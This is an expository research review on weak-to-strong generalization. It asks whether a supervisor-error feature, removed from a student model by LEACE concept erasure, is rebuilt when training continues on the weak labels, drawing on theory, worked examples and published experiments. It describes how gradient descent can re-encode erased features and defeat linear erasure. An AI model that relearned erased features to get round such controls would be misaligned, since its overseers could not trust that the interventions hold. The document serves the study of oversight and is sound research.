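# Re-emergence of erased supervisor-error features during continued training on weak labels

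## Weak labels, supervisor errors and what linear erasure guarantees

Machine-learning models often train on labels from a source less capable than themselves, such as a smaller model or a person judging work too hard for them to judge well. The source is called the weak supervisor, the model is the strong student, and the labels are weak labels, whether right or wrong. The student can learn the supervisor's mistakes along with the task, and its internal state may come to contain information that predicts where the supervisor errs. Researchers can delete such information with a technique called concept erasure. But training on weak labels rewards the student for predicting the errors, so further training may bring the information back. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would erase this information from a student and then continue training it on the same labels. The evidence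 therefore has to come from theory and from related cases, such as gender in classifiers of biographies or scenery in photographs of birds.

### A weak supervisor and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They were concerned about a future in which humans must supervise models that outperform them. Since they had no such model to study, they put a small model in the human's place. They fine-tuned a small pretrained language model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a large pretrained model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers and called its score the strong ceiling.

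The student can end up in two quite different places. The large model may already represent the task well from pretraining, in which case the weak labels only need to point at it, and the student can be right where the supervisor was wrong. Or the student can learn to reproduce the supervisor, errors included, which is after all what the training objective asks for. Most students land in between. Burns and colleagues measure where with the performance gap recovered (PGR), which the research group EleutherAI, in its own experiments on open models, writes out as

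$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Each term is a score on test examples with correct answers. If the supervisor scores 70%, the student 76% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered 6 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, a PGR of 0.3. A PGR of 1 means that weak labels worked as well as correct ones. As EleutherAI notes, a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly gets a PGR of 0, even though its loss on the weak labels is near its minimum. A falling training loss therefore doesn't show that the student is becoming more accurate.

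Reported PGR values vary a lot. Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when they fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report a best PGR of 0.23 after seven days of tuning four published methods on a chat-preference dataset. Nine Claude agents working on the same problem reached 0.97 in five days. When the researchers applied one of the agents' top methods to Anthropic's production training, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the student, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. A high PGR on one dataset is therefore only weak evidence that a method has dealt with supervisor errors in general.

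### The supervisor-error feature

At each layer, a neural network represents its input as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input by comparing a weighted sum of these numbers with a threshold. For example, EleutherAI fitted linear probes to the activations at layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3 8B to predict the weak model's answers.

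The supervisor-error feature is the information in the student's activations that predicts where the weak label is wrong. A linear probe may be able to find it, or finding it may require a more flexible probe. *Trust Functions* (2026) gives some reason to expect such a feature. It presents a method that learns from internal activations which weak labels to trust, which presupposes that activations carry a signal about correctness. However, Burns and colleagues warn that today's strong models may not have learned features useful for imitating a weak model, whereas a future model will probably have salient representations of human behaviour. Experiments with today's pairs of models could therefore understate how easily a student learns its supervisor's errors.

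### Linear guardedness

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines what it means to remove such a feature completely, as far as linear probes can detect, and later work builds on this definition. Let $X$ be the activations and $Z$ the concept, a class such as "weak label right" or "weak label wrong". Then $X$ linearly guards $Z$ if no linear predictor of $Z$ from $X$ does better than always giving the same answer. This must hold for every convex loss function, so the definition does not depend on which one is used.

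They prove this equivalent to two conditions that are much easier to check. One is that the average activation is the same in every class. The other is that every coordinate of $X$ has zero covariance with every class indicator:

$$X \text{ linearly guards } Z \iff \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=j] = \mathbb{E}[X] \text{ for all } j \iff \operatorname{Cov}(X, Z) = 0$$

The step from equal means to guardedness is short. For a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's mean activation (Jensen's inequality). If all classes share one mean, the predictor does no better than the constant answer it gives at that point, so reading $X$ has gained nothing. For the reverse, suppose a constant answer is the best available under cross-entropy loss. Then no small change to the predictor's weights can lower the loss, and writing out that condition forces the means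 to coincide. The link to covariance is a one-line identity, with $Z_j$ equal to 1 for class $j$ and 0 otherwise:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z=j)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid Z=j] - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\big)$$

Guardedness depends only on class averages, so the choice of classes matters. For example, a yes/no task might have as many true yeses as noes, with a supervisor that errs equally often on both. One coordinate of the activations might hold the weak label, and a model needs only this coordinate to imitate the supervisor. Half the weak labels are then yes, both among the examples the supervisor gets wrong and among those it gets right. The coordinate has the same average in both groups, so erasing "right versus wrong" leaves it unchanged.

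Erasing the direction of the error (wrongly yes, wrongly no, or right) removes too much. An example wrongly labeled yes is truly a no, and vice versa. If these groups had the same average features, any linear classifier would have to give true yeses and true noes the same average score on the mislabeled examples, which are the only ones where the student could beat its supervisor.

The sensible approach is to compare activations where the supervisor was right with those where it was wrong, separately for examples whose true answer is yes and those whose true answer is no, and to erase both differences. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim and colleagues, 2026) also conditions on the task label, but it erases a personal attribute, such as gender, to keep it out of transmitted data. For supervisor errors, any version of this method needs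 a set of examples with trusted answers to identify which weak labels are wrong.

### The LEACE eraser

A linear eraser replaces each activation vector $x$ with $Px + b$, for some matrix $P$ and constant vector $b$. The covariance of the result with the concept is $P\Sigma_{XZ}$, where $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the covariance between activations and concept. Erasure therefore succeeds exactly when $P$ sends to zero every direction in which the two covary. Plenty of matrices do that, including the zero matrix, which destroys everything else too. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the eraser that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance:

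$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}} W \,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]), \qquad W = (\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$$

Here $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the superscript $+$ marks a pseudoinverse (the ordinary inverse, where one exists), and $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. The formula amounts to three steps:

1. Whiten. Multiplying by $W$ stretches and rotates the cloud of activations until it has the same spread in every direction.
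2. Project. In the whitened space, remove each point's component along the directions that covary with the concept.
3. Unwhiten. Undo the first step, which restores the original scales and correlations.

An example from Belrose and colleagues fits in two dimensions. Read its first coordinate $x_1$ as the true answer (+1 for yes, −1 for no) and the concept $z$ as supervisor error (+1 for a wrong label, −1 for a right one). The second coordinate mixes the two: $x_2 = x_1 + z$. Let $x_1$ and $z$ be independent, with both values equally likely. A supervisor wrong half the time would be useless in practice, but it keeps the numbers round. The matrices are then

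$$\Sigma_{XX} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Sigma_{XZ} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W = \frac{1}{\sqrt{5}} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W\Sigma_{XZ} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{5}} \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the four possible activations pass through the steps as follows.

| True answer | Supervisor | Activations | Whitened | Projected | Unwhitened |
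|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | wrong | (1, 2) | (0.45, 1.34) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) |
| yes | right | (1, 0) | (1.34, −0.45) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) |
| no | wrong | (−1, 0) | (−1.34, 0.45) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) |
| no | right | (−1, −2) | (−0.45, −1.34) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) |

After whitening, each point's component along $W\Sigma_{XZ}$ is exactly $z$, so the projection subtracts the error and nothing else. The true answer survives in both coordinates. Multiplied out, the three steps give

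$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which discards $x_2$ and puts a copy of $x_1$ in its place. A cruder eraser would set $x_2$ to zero. It would guard the concept just as well, but at a mean squared change of 2 where LEACE needs 1.

In this example, projecting out the direction of a linear probe for the concept does not erase the concept. The perfect probe is $x_2 - x_1$, which equals $z$. Its direction is (−1, 1), while the activations covary with the error along (0, 1). Projecting out (−1, 1) leaves $x_1 + x_2 = 2x_1 + z$, which still rises with $z$. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports the same problem in a small trained network. The cosine between the probe direction and the covariance direction was only 0.27 to 0.52, and a linear probe could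 still read the feature perfectly after the probe direction was projected out.

### When the encoder is frozen and when it is not

LEACE uses the means and covariances of a particular sample of activations, so its guarantee covers that sample and, approximately, new data from the same distribution. Whether training changes that distribution depends on whether it updates the encoder (the layers up to the erasure) or only the head (the classifier on top of them). If the encoder is frozen, the activations don't change, and no choice of weights gives a linear score that covaries with the erased concept.

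For a student with a frozen encoder this has a rather strong consequence. Suppose the eraser has removed the difference between right and wrong labels within each true class, and a linear head then trains on the weak labels by least squares. Write $y$ for the true label and $\tilde{y}$ for the weak one (0 or 1), and $e_0$ and $e_1$ for the supervisor's error rates on true 0s and true 1s. Within a class, the erased activations $r$ no longer covary with whether the label is wrong. Only the class averages matter, and the average weak label moves from $e_0$ in class 0 to $1 - e_1$ in class 1. Hence

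$$\operatorname{Cov}(r, \tilde{y}) = (1 - e_0 - e_1)\,\operatorname{Cov}(r, y)$$

A least-squares head depends on the labels only through this covariance, apart from its constant term. So the head trained on weak labels has the same weights as one trained on correct labels, scaled down by a constant factor, and it ranks every example in the same order. With 20% errors in each class, the factor is 0.6. This exact relationship is specific to squared loss. Both heads are trained on the erased activations, so even the one trained on correct labels may score below the original ceiling if the erasure removed useful information.

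The choice of eraser matters little in this setting. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that a linear head refitted without regularization makes the same predictions after any two projections that remove the same directions. The predictions differ when the head is regularized or is not refitted after erasure. For those cases, they offer an alternative to LEACE that also preserves the covariance between activations and the task label.

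Belrose and colleagues tested the frozen case on BERT, an older language model. They used LEACE to erase gender from its embeddings of short biographies, and predicted each person's profession from the embeddings. After erasure, a logistic-regression probe for gender did no better than chance, while accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between the sexes in true positive rate (how often the classifier recognizes a person's actual profession) shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier on the erased embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap widened again to 0.158.

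This is a useful warning because the guarantee held. Guardedness equalizes average scores between the sexes but doesn't constrain error rates within one profession. Picking the highest of many scores is also nonlinear. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, a two-class classifier's predictions cannot leak the erased concept, but a classifier with more classes can leak it completely. Burns and colleagues turned all their language benchmarks into yes/no questions, which is the safer case. More generally, linear erasure directly controls only what a probe can read in the activations. How much the output depends on that information (the model's reliance on the feature) is a separate quantity.

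The guarantee does not cover nonlinear predictors. For example, a coordinate could be 0 wherever the weak label is right, and +1 or −1 equally often wherever it is wrong. Its mean is zero in both groups, so it passes the test for guardedness, but its square identifies every error. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tries to handle such cases by adding a nonlinear stage after a LEACE-type projection. The gap matters most for erasure in the middle of a network, because the layers above can compute nonlinear functions of the erased representation.

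Once the encoder trains as well, even the linear guarantee no longer holds. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a few training steps change the first coordinate from $x_1$ to $x_1 + z/2$ and leave the second unchanged. The old eraser still replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first. Its output now averages (½, ½) on wrong labels and (−½, −½) on right ones, so a new linear probe can detect the error again. Eid and colleagues argue that this applies to LEACE in general, because the frozen projector keeps removing the same directions while the encoder moves the information into others.

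Re-encoding is the return of an erased feature along a new direction that a newly fitted linear probe can detect. A feature can also return as a nonlinear code, which linear probes cannot detect but later layers can use. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues proposed building erasure into training, but left open whether gradient-based optimization would defeat the erasure by producing such codes.

### Three regimes of erasure during training

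Someone who wants to erase a feature and continue training has three main options, and can apply each at one layer or at every layer.

| Regime | What one computes | When | What remains at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time weight edit | An eraser, multiplied into the existing weights | Once, before training continues | Ordinary weights, with no separate eraser |
| Fixed projection | An eraser, inserted as an extra step after a layer | Once, before training continues | The same eraser, still in place |
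| Refreshed projection | A new eraser, fitted to the current activations | Every $K$ training steps | The last eraser fitted, from then on constant |

The one-time weight edit applies to a layer that computes $Ag + c$ from its input $g$. Replacing $A$ with $PA$ and $c$ with $Pc + b$ makes the layer output erased activations directly, without extra computation. Where several layers add their outputs to the same activations, as in a transformer, the edit has to cover each of them. The edit does not constrain later training, so the next gradient step can change the weights in any direction, including the one that $P$ removed, and the feature could in principle return exactly where it was.

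A fixed projection closes that route because every forward pass, during and after training, goes through the same $P$. The layers above still receive whatever the encoder writes in other directions, but nothing it writes into the removed ones. The projection also has to stay in the finished model, because the upper layers have trained only on erased activations and the encoder may still be producing the original feature below the projection.

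Refitting the projection during training lets the eraser follow the feature as it moves. Fel and colleagues refit every 20 steps in one small network, while Eid and colleagues refit every five passes through the training data, using a rolling buffer of recent activations. For supervisor errors, this requires trusted answers throughout training, whereas the other regimes need them only once. Between refits the linear guarantee is out of date, and the final eraser may be slightly out of date too. On photographs of faces, a linear probe for gender reached 53.8% accuracy after training with refits, compared with 50.2% when Eid and colleagues instead fitted the projector to a finished, frozen encoder.

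## What weak-to-strong training shows about the reward for copying errors

Erasing a supervisor-error feature leaves the weak labels as they were, so they still reward the student for predicting the supervisor's errors.

### The size of the reward

Suppose a supervisor answers yes/no questions and gets 20% of them wrong. Most of its errors fall on the 20% of questions that share some feature, such as being unusually long. It gets 80% of those questions wrong, but only 5% of the rest.

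The comparison is between two calibrated students, whose probabilities match the actual frequencies of the weak labels. The first can identify the true answer to every question but cannot predict when the supervisor errs, so it always gives the true answer a probability of 0.8. The second also detects the feature, so it gives the true answer a probability of 0.2 where the feature is present and 0.95 elsewhere. The training loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the student gave the weak label, averaged over items and measured in nats.

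| Items | Share of items | Supervisor wrong | Loss, truth only | Loss, truth and feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 20% | 80% | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| Feature absent | 80% | 5% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| All | 100% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.26 |

Using the feature lowers the loss by 0.24 nats, nearly half of the first student's loss, but it also makes the student less accurate. The second student's more probable answer is false on every item with the feature, so its accuracy is 80%, the same as the supervisor's, while the first student's is 100%. The second student agrees with 92% of the weak labels, and the first student agrees with 80%.

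The gradient supports the same conclusion. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the student's output score is the predicted probability minus the label. The first student assigns an 80% probability to the supervisor being right, whether or not the feature is present, but the supervisor is right on 20% of the items with the feature and 95% of the others. The student is therefore off by +0.6 on the first group and −0.15 on the second. These residuals cancel on average, but they correlate with the feature, so weight changes that use the feature to shrink them will reduce the loss. Erasing the feature leaves the second student with the same residuals as the first. A linear head on a frozen encoder cannot reduce them, but a trainable encoder can, at a speed that depends on the dynamics of gradient descent.

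Some error features reduce the training loss much less. If the supervisor were wrong on 25% of the items with the feature and 18.75% of the others, using the feature would lower the loss by only 0.002 nats. The student would still assign the true answer the highest probability on every item, with slightly different confidence in the two groups. A calibrated student's answers flip only where the supervisor is wrong more than half the time, so an erased feature could return to the activations without any visible drop in accuracy.

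If the 20% of errors were purely random, the error rate would be 20% whether or not any given feature was present, and the first student's 0.50 nats would already be the best possible loss on new items. The student could lower its training loss further only by memorizing individual examples. There would be no supervisor-error feature to erase, so further training could not bring one back.

### Students overfit to their supervisors

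In 2023, Burns and colleagues looked for this effect by tracking students' accuracy against the correct answers while the students trained on weak labels. One task was reward modeling for ChatGPT, predicting which of several replies people prefer. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student had seen each example at most once, so it can't have been memorizing them. It must have been learning something general about how the supervisor labels, which is what a supervisor-error feature would provide.

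Stopping each run at its best point, judged against correct answers, showed how much performance was lost by training past it. Someone with only weak labels could not find that point. On language benchmarks, stopping there recovered 15 percentage points more of the performance gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than using the weak labels to decide when to stop. On reward modeling, the improvement was about 5 points.

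Agreement between student and supervisor is a second measure of error copying. On yes/no questions, a student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, which means those students reproduced some of its errors.

However, larger students reproduced fewer of the supervisor's errors, even though larger models have more capacity to imitate and the researchers did not stop training early. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger pretrained models to fit, at least with limited fine-tuning data. This result seems to conflict with the finding that overfitting was worst when the student was much larger than the supervisor. Probably, a much larger student gets further above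 its supervisor early in training, so it has more accuracy to lose and can still end up ahead. For re-emergence, the lower rate of copying suggests that a large student might fail to earn much of the reward available for copying errors, at least with the kinds of errors that small models make today.

A student that imitates errors in its outputs can also still represent the truth internally. Burns and colleagues used correct answers to train linear probes on final-layer activations. The probes averaged 72% accuracy on the pretrained model and 78% after fine-tuning on weak labels, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned on correct answers. Training on flawed labels therefore made the true answer easier to read from the activations, so an eraser applied at that stage would need to preserve that information. The experiment doesn't show whether the errors also became easier to read, because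 the probes were trained to predict correct answers.

### Errors that are easy to imitate

The calculation above predicts that two supervisors with the same accuracy can produce very different students. Burns and colleagues tested this in a setting where they controlled how easy the errors were to copy. They saved a mid-sized model's activations on a set of science questions. Each supervisor was a logistic regression that used only the first $k$ coordinates of these activations, trained on 10,000 questions. The student was a logistic regression on all the coordinates, trained on the supervisor's labels for 13,000 other questions. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra coordinates.

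These students barely improved on their supervisors, and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right. The researchers then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct ones, randomly flipping enough of them to match the supervisors' accuracy. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels. In a third version, the researchers added random flips to the labels of the supervisor that used 300 coordinates. The student averaged away this noise but kept the supervisor's systematic errors, so its accuracy was close to the supervisor's before the flips.

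Fine-tuned language models behaved similarly. Burns and colleagues built several sets of labels with equal accuracy, including one in which the errors fell on the longest prompts. Students trained on labels from a real weak model often generalized well for a while and then began to learn the errors. They learned the errors much faster when these fell on the longest prompts. Students often improved throughout training when the errors were random.

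In the most extreme test, each prompt included the supervisor's answer as an opinion, so the student only had to copy it. The average performance gap recovered was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. A remedy that had reached about 0.8 on the original tasks reached only 0.046 in this test. These experiments are the best evidence that the reward depends on how predictable the errors are. However, they cover errors that students learn for the first time, not errors that have been erased.

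### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student beat its supervisor on 21 of the 25 datasets, and the other four were uninformative because every model was nearly perfect on them.

The team trained for three passes through the data and kept the version of the student that best predicted the weak labels on held-out examples. This selection method protects against memorizing examples but not against learning a supervisor-error feature, because a student that uses such a feature predicts new weak labels better. Burns and colleagues found a 10-point difference between the two ways of stopping, which is consistent with this explanation.

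Most of EleutherAI's attempts to improve on ordinary weak-to-strong training failed. Two rounds of relabeling the data with the trained student and training a fresh copy gave no consistent improvement. Two alternative loss functions didn't help consistently either. The team also tried to find bad labels by training simple classifiers on the student's activations to predict the weak labels, then dropping the 10% of examples where classifier and label disagreed most. Students trained on the filtered data generally did worse than ordinary ones. This suggests that a supervisor-error feature may be hard to locate without trusted answers, although the team tested only simple classifiers on one pair of models.

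The most promising intervention was a confidence loss, which is also the remedy that Burns and colleagues used. It replaces the weak label $f_w$ as the training target with a mixture of that label and the student's own current answer $\hat f$, rounded to 0 or 1:

$$(1-\alpha)\, f_w + \alpha\, \hat f$$

In EleutherAI's runs with $\alpha = 0.5$, the auxiliary confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. This is weak evidence that it typically helps ($p = 0.135$ on one test and $0.079$ on another). Burns and colleagues had found large gains mainly when the student was much bigger than the supervisor.

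The worked example shows why such a loss might help where erasure does not. On items with the feature, the weak label is false 80% of the time. If the student currently gives the true answer, the average target for the false answer is only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so training still favors the true one. If the student already gives the false answer, the average target for that answer is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so training reinforces it. The confidence loss therefore changes what training rewards, but it strengthens whichever answer the student gives first. This may be why it did so little when the prompt contained the supervisor's opinion from the start.

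### When students inherit errors

Theory from 2025 and 2026 explains why students often learn the task before they learn the supervisor's mistakes, and why they learn the mistakes later. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer and trainable output weights. The supervisor makes errors only because it has fewer neurons than the student. The paper shows that the student can do far better than its supervisor if training stops early.

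Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, worked out the student's error at every stopping time in the same setting. For a very wide student, one can split the supervisor's function into patterns $e_i$, each with a coefficient $a_i$. After training for time $t$, the student computes

$$f_t = \sum_i \left(1 - e^{-\psi_i t}\right) a_i\, e_i$$

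where $\psi_i$ is the rate at which the network learns pattern $i$. When the task lies in fast patterns and many of the supervisor's mistakes lie in slow ones, there is a period in which the student has most of the first and little of the second. Under the best conditions its error is about the square of the supervisor's, so an error of 10% of the target's variance becomes roughly 1%. (For the networks they study, this rests on an approximation that they checked in simulations but did not prove.) If training never stops, every factor in parentheses goes to 1 and the student becomes a copy of the supervisor. Tasks that mix simple and complex patterns are harder, because the complex part may need more training time than the simple part can tolerate.

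The formula also implies that training would restore a mistake's coefficient if someone set it to zero and continued training, because training always pulls each coefficient towards the supervisor's value $a_i$. But the formula describes a component of the output in a network whose features never change, so it can't show what a trained encoder would do.

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyzed a student that does learn features. Their artificial data contain easy signals, hard signals and noise. The supervisor is linear and can only guess on items that have hard signals alone. The student is a small nonlinear network that can learn both kinds of signal, because many items contain both and the supervisor labels those items correctly using the easy one. They proved that, with plenty of data, the student reaches a point early in training when it gives the true answer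 on every training item, including the mislabeled ones.

In one experiment, a supervisor with 85.1% accuracy labeled 20,000 items. The student reached nearly perfect test accuracy, then got worse as it continued to fit the labels. In similar runs, accuracy often ended near or below the supervisor's. This decline has been observed but not proved as a theorem. Oh and colleagues suggest that once the student fits the correctly labeled items, those items contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The mislabeled items, on which the student's answers still differ from the labels, then dominate the gradient and undo what the student had learned about the hard signals. If so, an erasure that restored the true answers would also restore the conditions for the decline.

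More training did not always harm the student. With 2,000 items, it fitted every weak label and still beat its supervisor, largely because it could fit the false labels by memorizing noise specific to each item. With 75 items, it also fitted every label but did no better than the supervisor. Results on altered images of handwritten digits roughly matched this pattern. Average gains there were largest at intermediate amounts of data, but results varied a lot between runs.

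In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) proved for linear regression that a well-regularized student can correct for a supervisor that overfit its own data. They also studied a student that already knows a hard feature from pretraining and learns an easy one from its supervisor. They note that too much training on the supervisor's labels can make this student forget the hard feature.

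### Skewed data and similar models

Real supervisors often err because they rely on a spurious correlation, a pattern that usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. For example, a classifier may recognize cows by the pasture behind them and fail on a cow in a desert. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, asked how such errors pass to a student. Their answer depends on the share of minority items (cows in deserts) in both the dataset that trained the supervisor and the dataset that the supervisor labels for the student.

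In their linear model, the student always improves on its supervisor when weak labels are plentiful and both were trained on data with the same share of minority items. The supervisor's background-related errors average out only on a mix like the one it learned from, and the student's advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the shares. With 40% minority items in the supervisor's data and 10% in the student's, the student can fail to improve on its supervisor even with unlimited weak labels, if the two groups are distinct enough.

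Experiments on four image datasets gave the same result. When the supervisor had learned from heavily skewed data, students gained less as the researchers balanced the data it labeled, even though balancing is a standard remedy for spurious correlations. A supervisor that relies on backgrounds is wrong mostly on minority items, so balanced data contain more of its systematic errors, and the training reward for predicting them is larger.

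Liu and colleagues got better results by retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident, with a loss that penalizes confident disagreement less. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the supervisor's data were skewed and the student's were balanced, the confident subset tended to contain fewer minority items, so the method works partly by removing examples on which the student is rewarded for copying the supervisor's errors. All these experiments froze the pretrained encoder and trained only the final classifier, so they can show a student coming to rely on a feature already present in the encoder, but not an erased feature re-emerging.

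In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 student-supervisor pairs on 15 language tasks. Before training, they measured how much more each pair agreed than their accuracies would produce by chance. Students gained less on tasks where they resembled their supervisors more (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy).

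This could mean that similar students copy more. It could equally mean that a similar student already makes the same mistakes, so it has less to learn from the correct labels on the remaining items. Goel and colleagues also tested the weakly trained student on items where the supervisor was wrong but a copy of the student trained on correct answers was right. The weakly trained student was right on 71.9% of these items. On the other 28%, it made errors it was capable of avoiding. This is perhaps the most direct estimate here of how much students inherit from the supervisor, though it may include some mistakes the student would have made anyway.

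### The missing experiment

A limited search found no direct test of re-emergence in a weak-to-strong student, though one may exist. The studies above show that weak labels can reward predicting the supervisor's errors, and that students with nothing erased often learn to predict them to some extent. They don't show whether a student would do the same after the error feature is erased. It might relearn the feature easily, since its later layers may still be set up to use it, or it might find another way to predict the errors. Accuracy and agreement with the supervisor don't measure how the student represents the errors, so a fall in accuracy or a rise in agreement can't distinguish re-encoding from a nonlinear code.

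Existing methods are enough for a direct test. Researchers could train a student until it starts to overfit to its supervisor, use trusted answers to erase from its representations the difference between correctly and incorrectly labeled items within each true class, and then continue training it on the same weak labels. At intervals, they would fit new linear and nonlinear probes and check the student's answers on held-out items that the supervisor got wrong. The important control is a second erased student that continues training on labels with the same accuracy but random errors. If the feature returned in both students, the cause would be something other than the reward for predicting errors, such as useful task information encoded in the same feature.

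In the closest existing work, Fel and colleagues project a concept out of a network, continue training, and track the gradients from that point. They study erased concepts in general, without a weak supervisor.

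## Theory of how gradient descent rebuilds an erased feature

Fel and colleagues first analyze those gradients in a two-layer linear network, which is simple enough to solve on paper. In this network, an erased feature begins to return at the first training step if the labels reward it. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from the same company, Goodfire, similarly predicts, without the mathematics, that when the data imply a concept, projecting it out of the gradient will eventually fail because the model will learn a new way to express it.

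### A two-layer linear model

Suppose a weak supervisor grades essays and gives longer ones higher marks than they deserve. A student trains on those marks. Its inputs are some core features $x_c$, which determine an essay's true mark, and the essay's length $u$. The weak label is

$$\tilde{y} = \beta_c^\top x_c + \beta_u u$$

plus random noise, which doesn't affect the average gradient. The first term is the true mark and the second is the supervisor's error, so $u$ is a supervisor-error feature. The mapping to weak supervision is not part of Fel and colleagues' paper, but the mathematics is the same for any unwanted feature that the labels reward.

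All inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and for now they are uncorrelated. The encoder multiplies them by a matrix $W$ (unrelated to the whitening matrix in LEACE) to produce activations $z = Wx$. One column, $W_u$, represents length, and the other columns, $W_c$, represent the core features. The head is a vector $w$, and the student's mark is $\hat{y} = w^\top z$. The coefficient $\hat\beta_u = w^\top W_u$ is the change in the student's mark per unit of length, so it measures the student's reliance on the error feature. Before erasure, the student has fitted the weak labels as well as it can, and $\hat\beta_u = \beta_u$.

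Erasure inserts a projection $P = I - AA^\top$ between encoder and head at time $t = 0$, where the columns of $A$ are orthonormal and span the directions that encode length. The student's mark becomes $\hat{y} = w^\top P W x$. For this to remove only length, length must have its own direction. Fel and colleagues assume that it does, as it might after pretraining, by giving $W$ orthonormal columns. The assumption matters because a two-layer linear network trained from small random weights would encode everything along a single direction, and no projection could separate the supervisor's error from the truth.

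After an exact erasure, the student's reliance on length is zero and its core coefficients are still $\beta_c$. It now gives every essay its true mark, but its loss on the weak labels (half the mean squared difference) has risen by $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta_u^2$.

### The gradient under a fixed projection

Let $\delta = \hat{y} - \tilde{y}$ be the difference between the student's mark and the weak label. Differentiating the loss with respect to the two sets of weights, and averaging over essays, gives

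$$\dot{w} = -PW\,\mathbb{E}[\delta x], \qquad \dot{W} = -(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta x]^\top$$

where a dot marks the rate of change during training with very small steps. Both expressions begin with $P$, and $A^\top P = 0$, so neither has any component along the erased directions. The old encoding of length therefore receives no gradient. It stays in the encoder, below the projection, where the head can't read it and training doesn't change it.

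The column that represents length changes at the rate $\dot{W}_u = -(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta u]$. Right after the erasure, the student's mark is too low by $\beta_u$ for each unit of length, as judged by the weak labels. Hence $\mathbb{E}[\delta u] = -\beta_u$ and

$$\dot{W}_u = \beta_u\, Pw$$

The rate on the right-hand side depends on $\beta_u$, which the labels determine, and on $Pw$, the part of the head that survives the projection. It does not depend on $W_u$, so the feature can regrow even after a perfect erasure, which leaves no remnants of the old encoding. The student's output depends on the core features through $Pw$, so no erasure that preserves the task can remove $Pw$.

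One gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the surviving part of $W_u$ from zero to $\eta\beta_u Pw$. The head reads this along $Pw$, which restores

$$\Delta\hat\beta_u = \eta\,\lVert Pw\rVert^2\beta_u$$

With $\lVert Pw\rVert^2 = 1$ and a step size of 0.1, the first step restores 10% of the lost reliance. At a step size of 0.001, half of the lost reliance would return after roughly 700 steps if $\lVert Pw\rVert^2$ stayed near 1. When Fel and colleagues simulated the linear network, the correlation between length's counterpart and one coordinate of the projected activations rose from 0.02 at the start to 0.32 by $t = 0.15$ and 0.61 by $t = 6$.

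*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that one gradient step on the supervisor's labels partly aligns a student's encoder with the direction the supervisor has learned. This supports the claim that a single step can be enough to rebuild an erased feature, although nothing had been erased from the student in the paper.

Gradient descent re-encodes the erased length feature in a new direction, which the head already uses to read the core features. Length and quality had separate directions before the erasure but now partly share one, so erasing length again would also damage the student's representation of quality.

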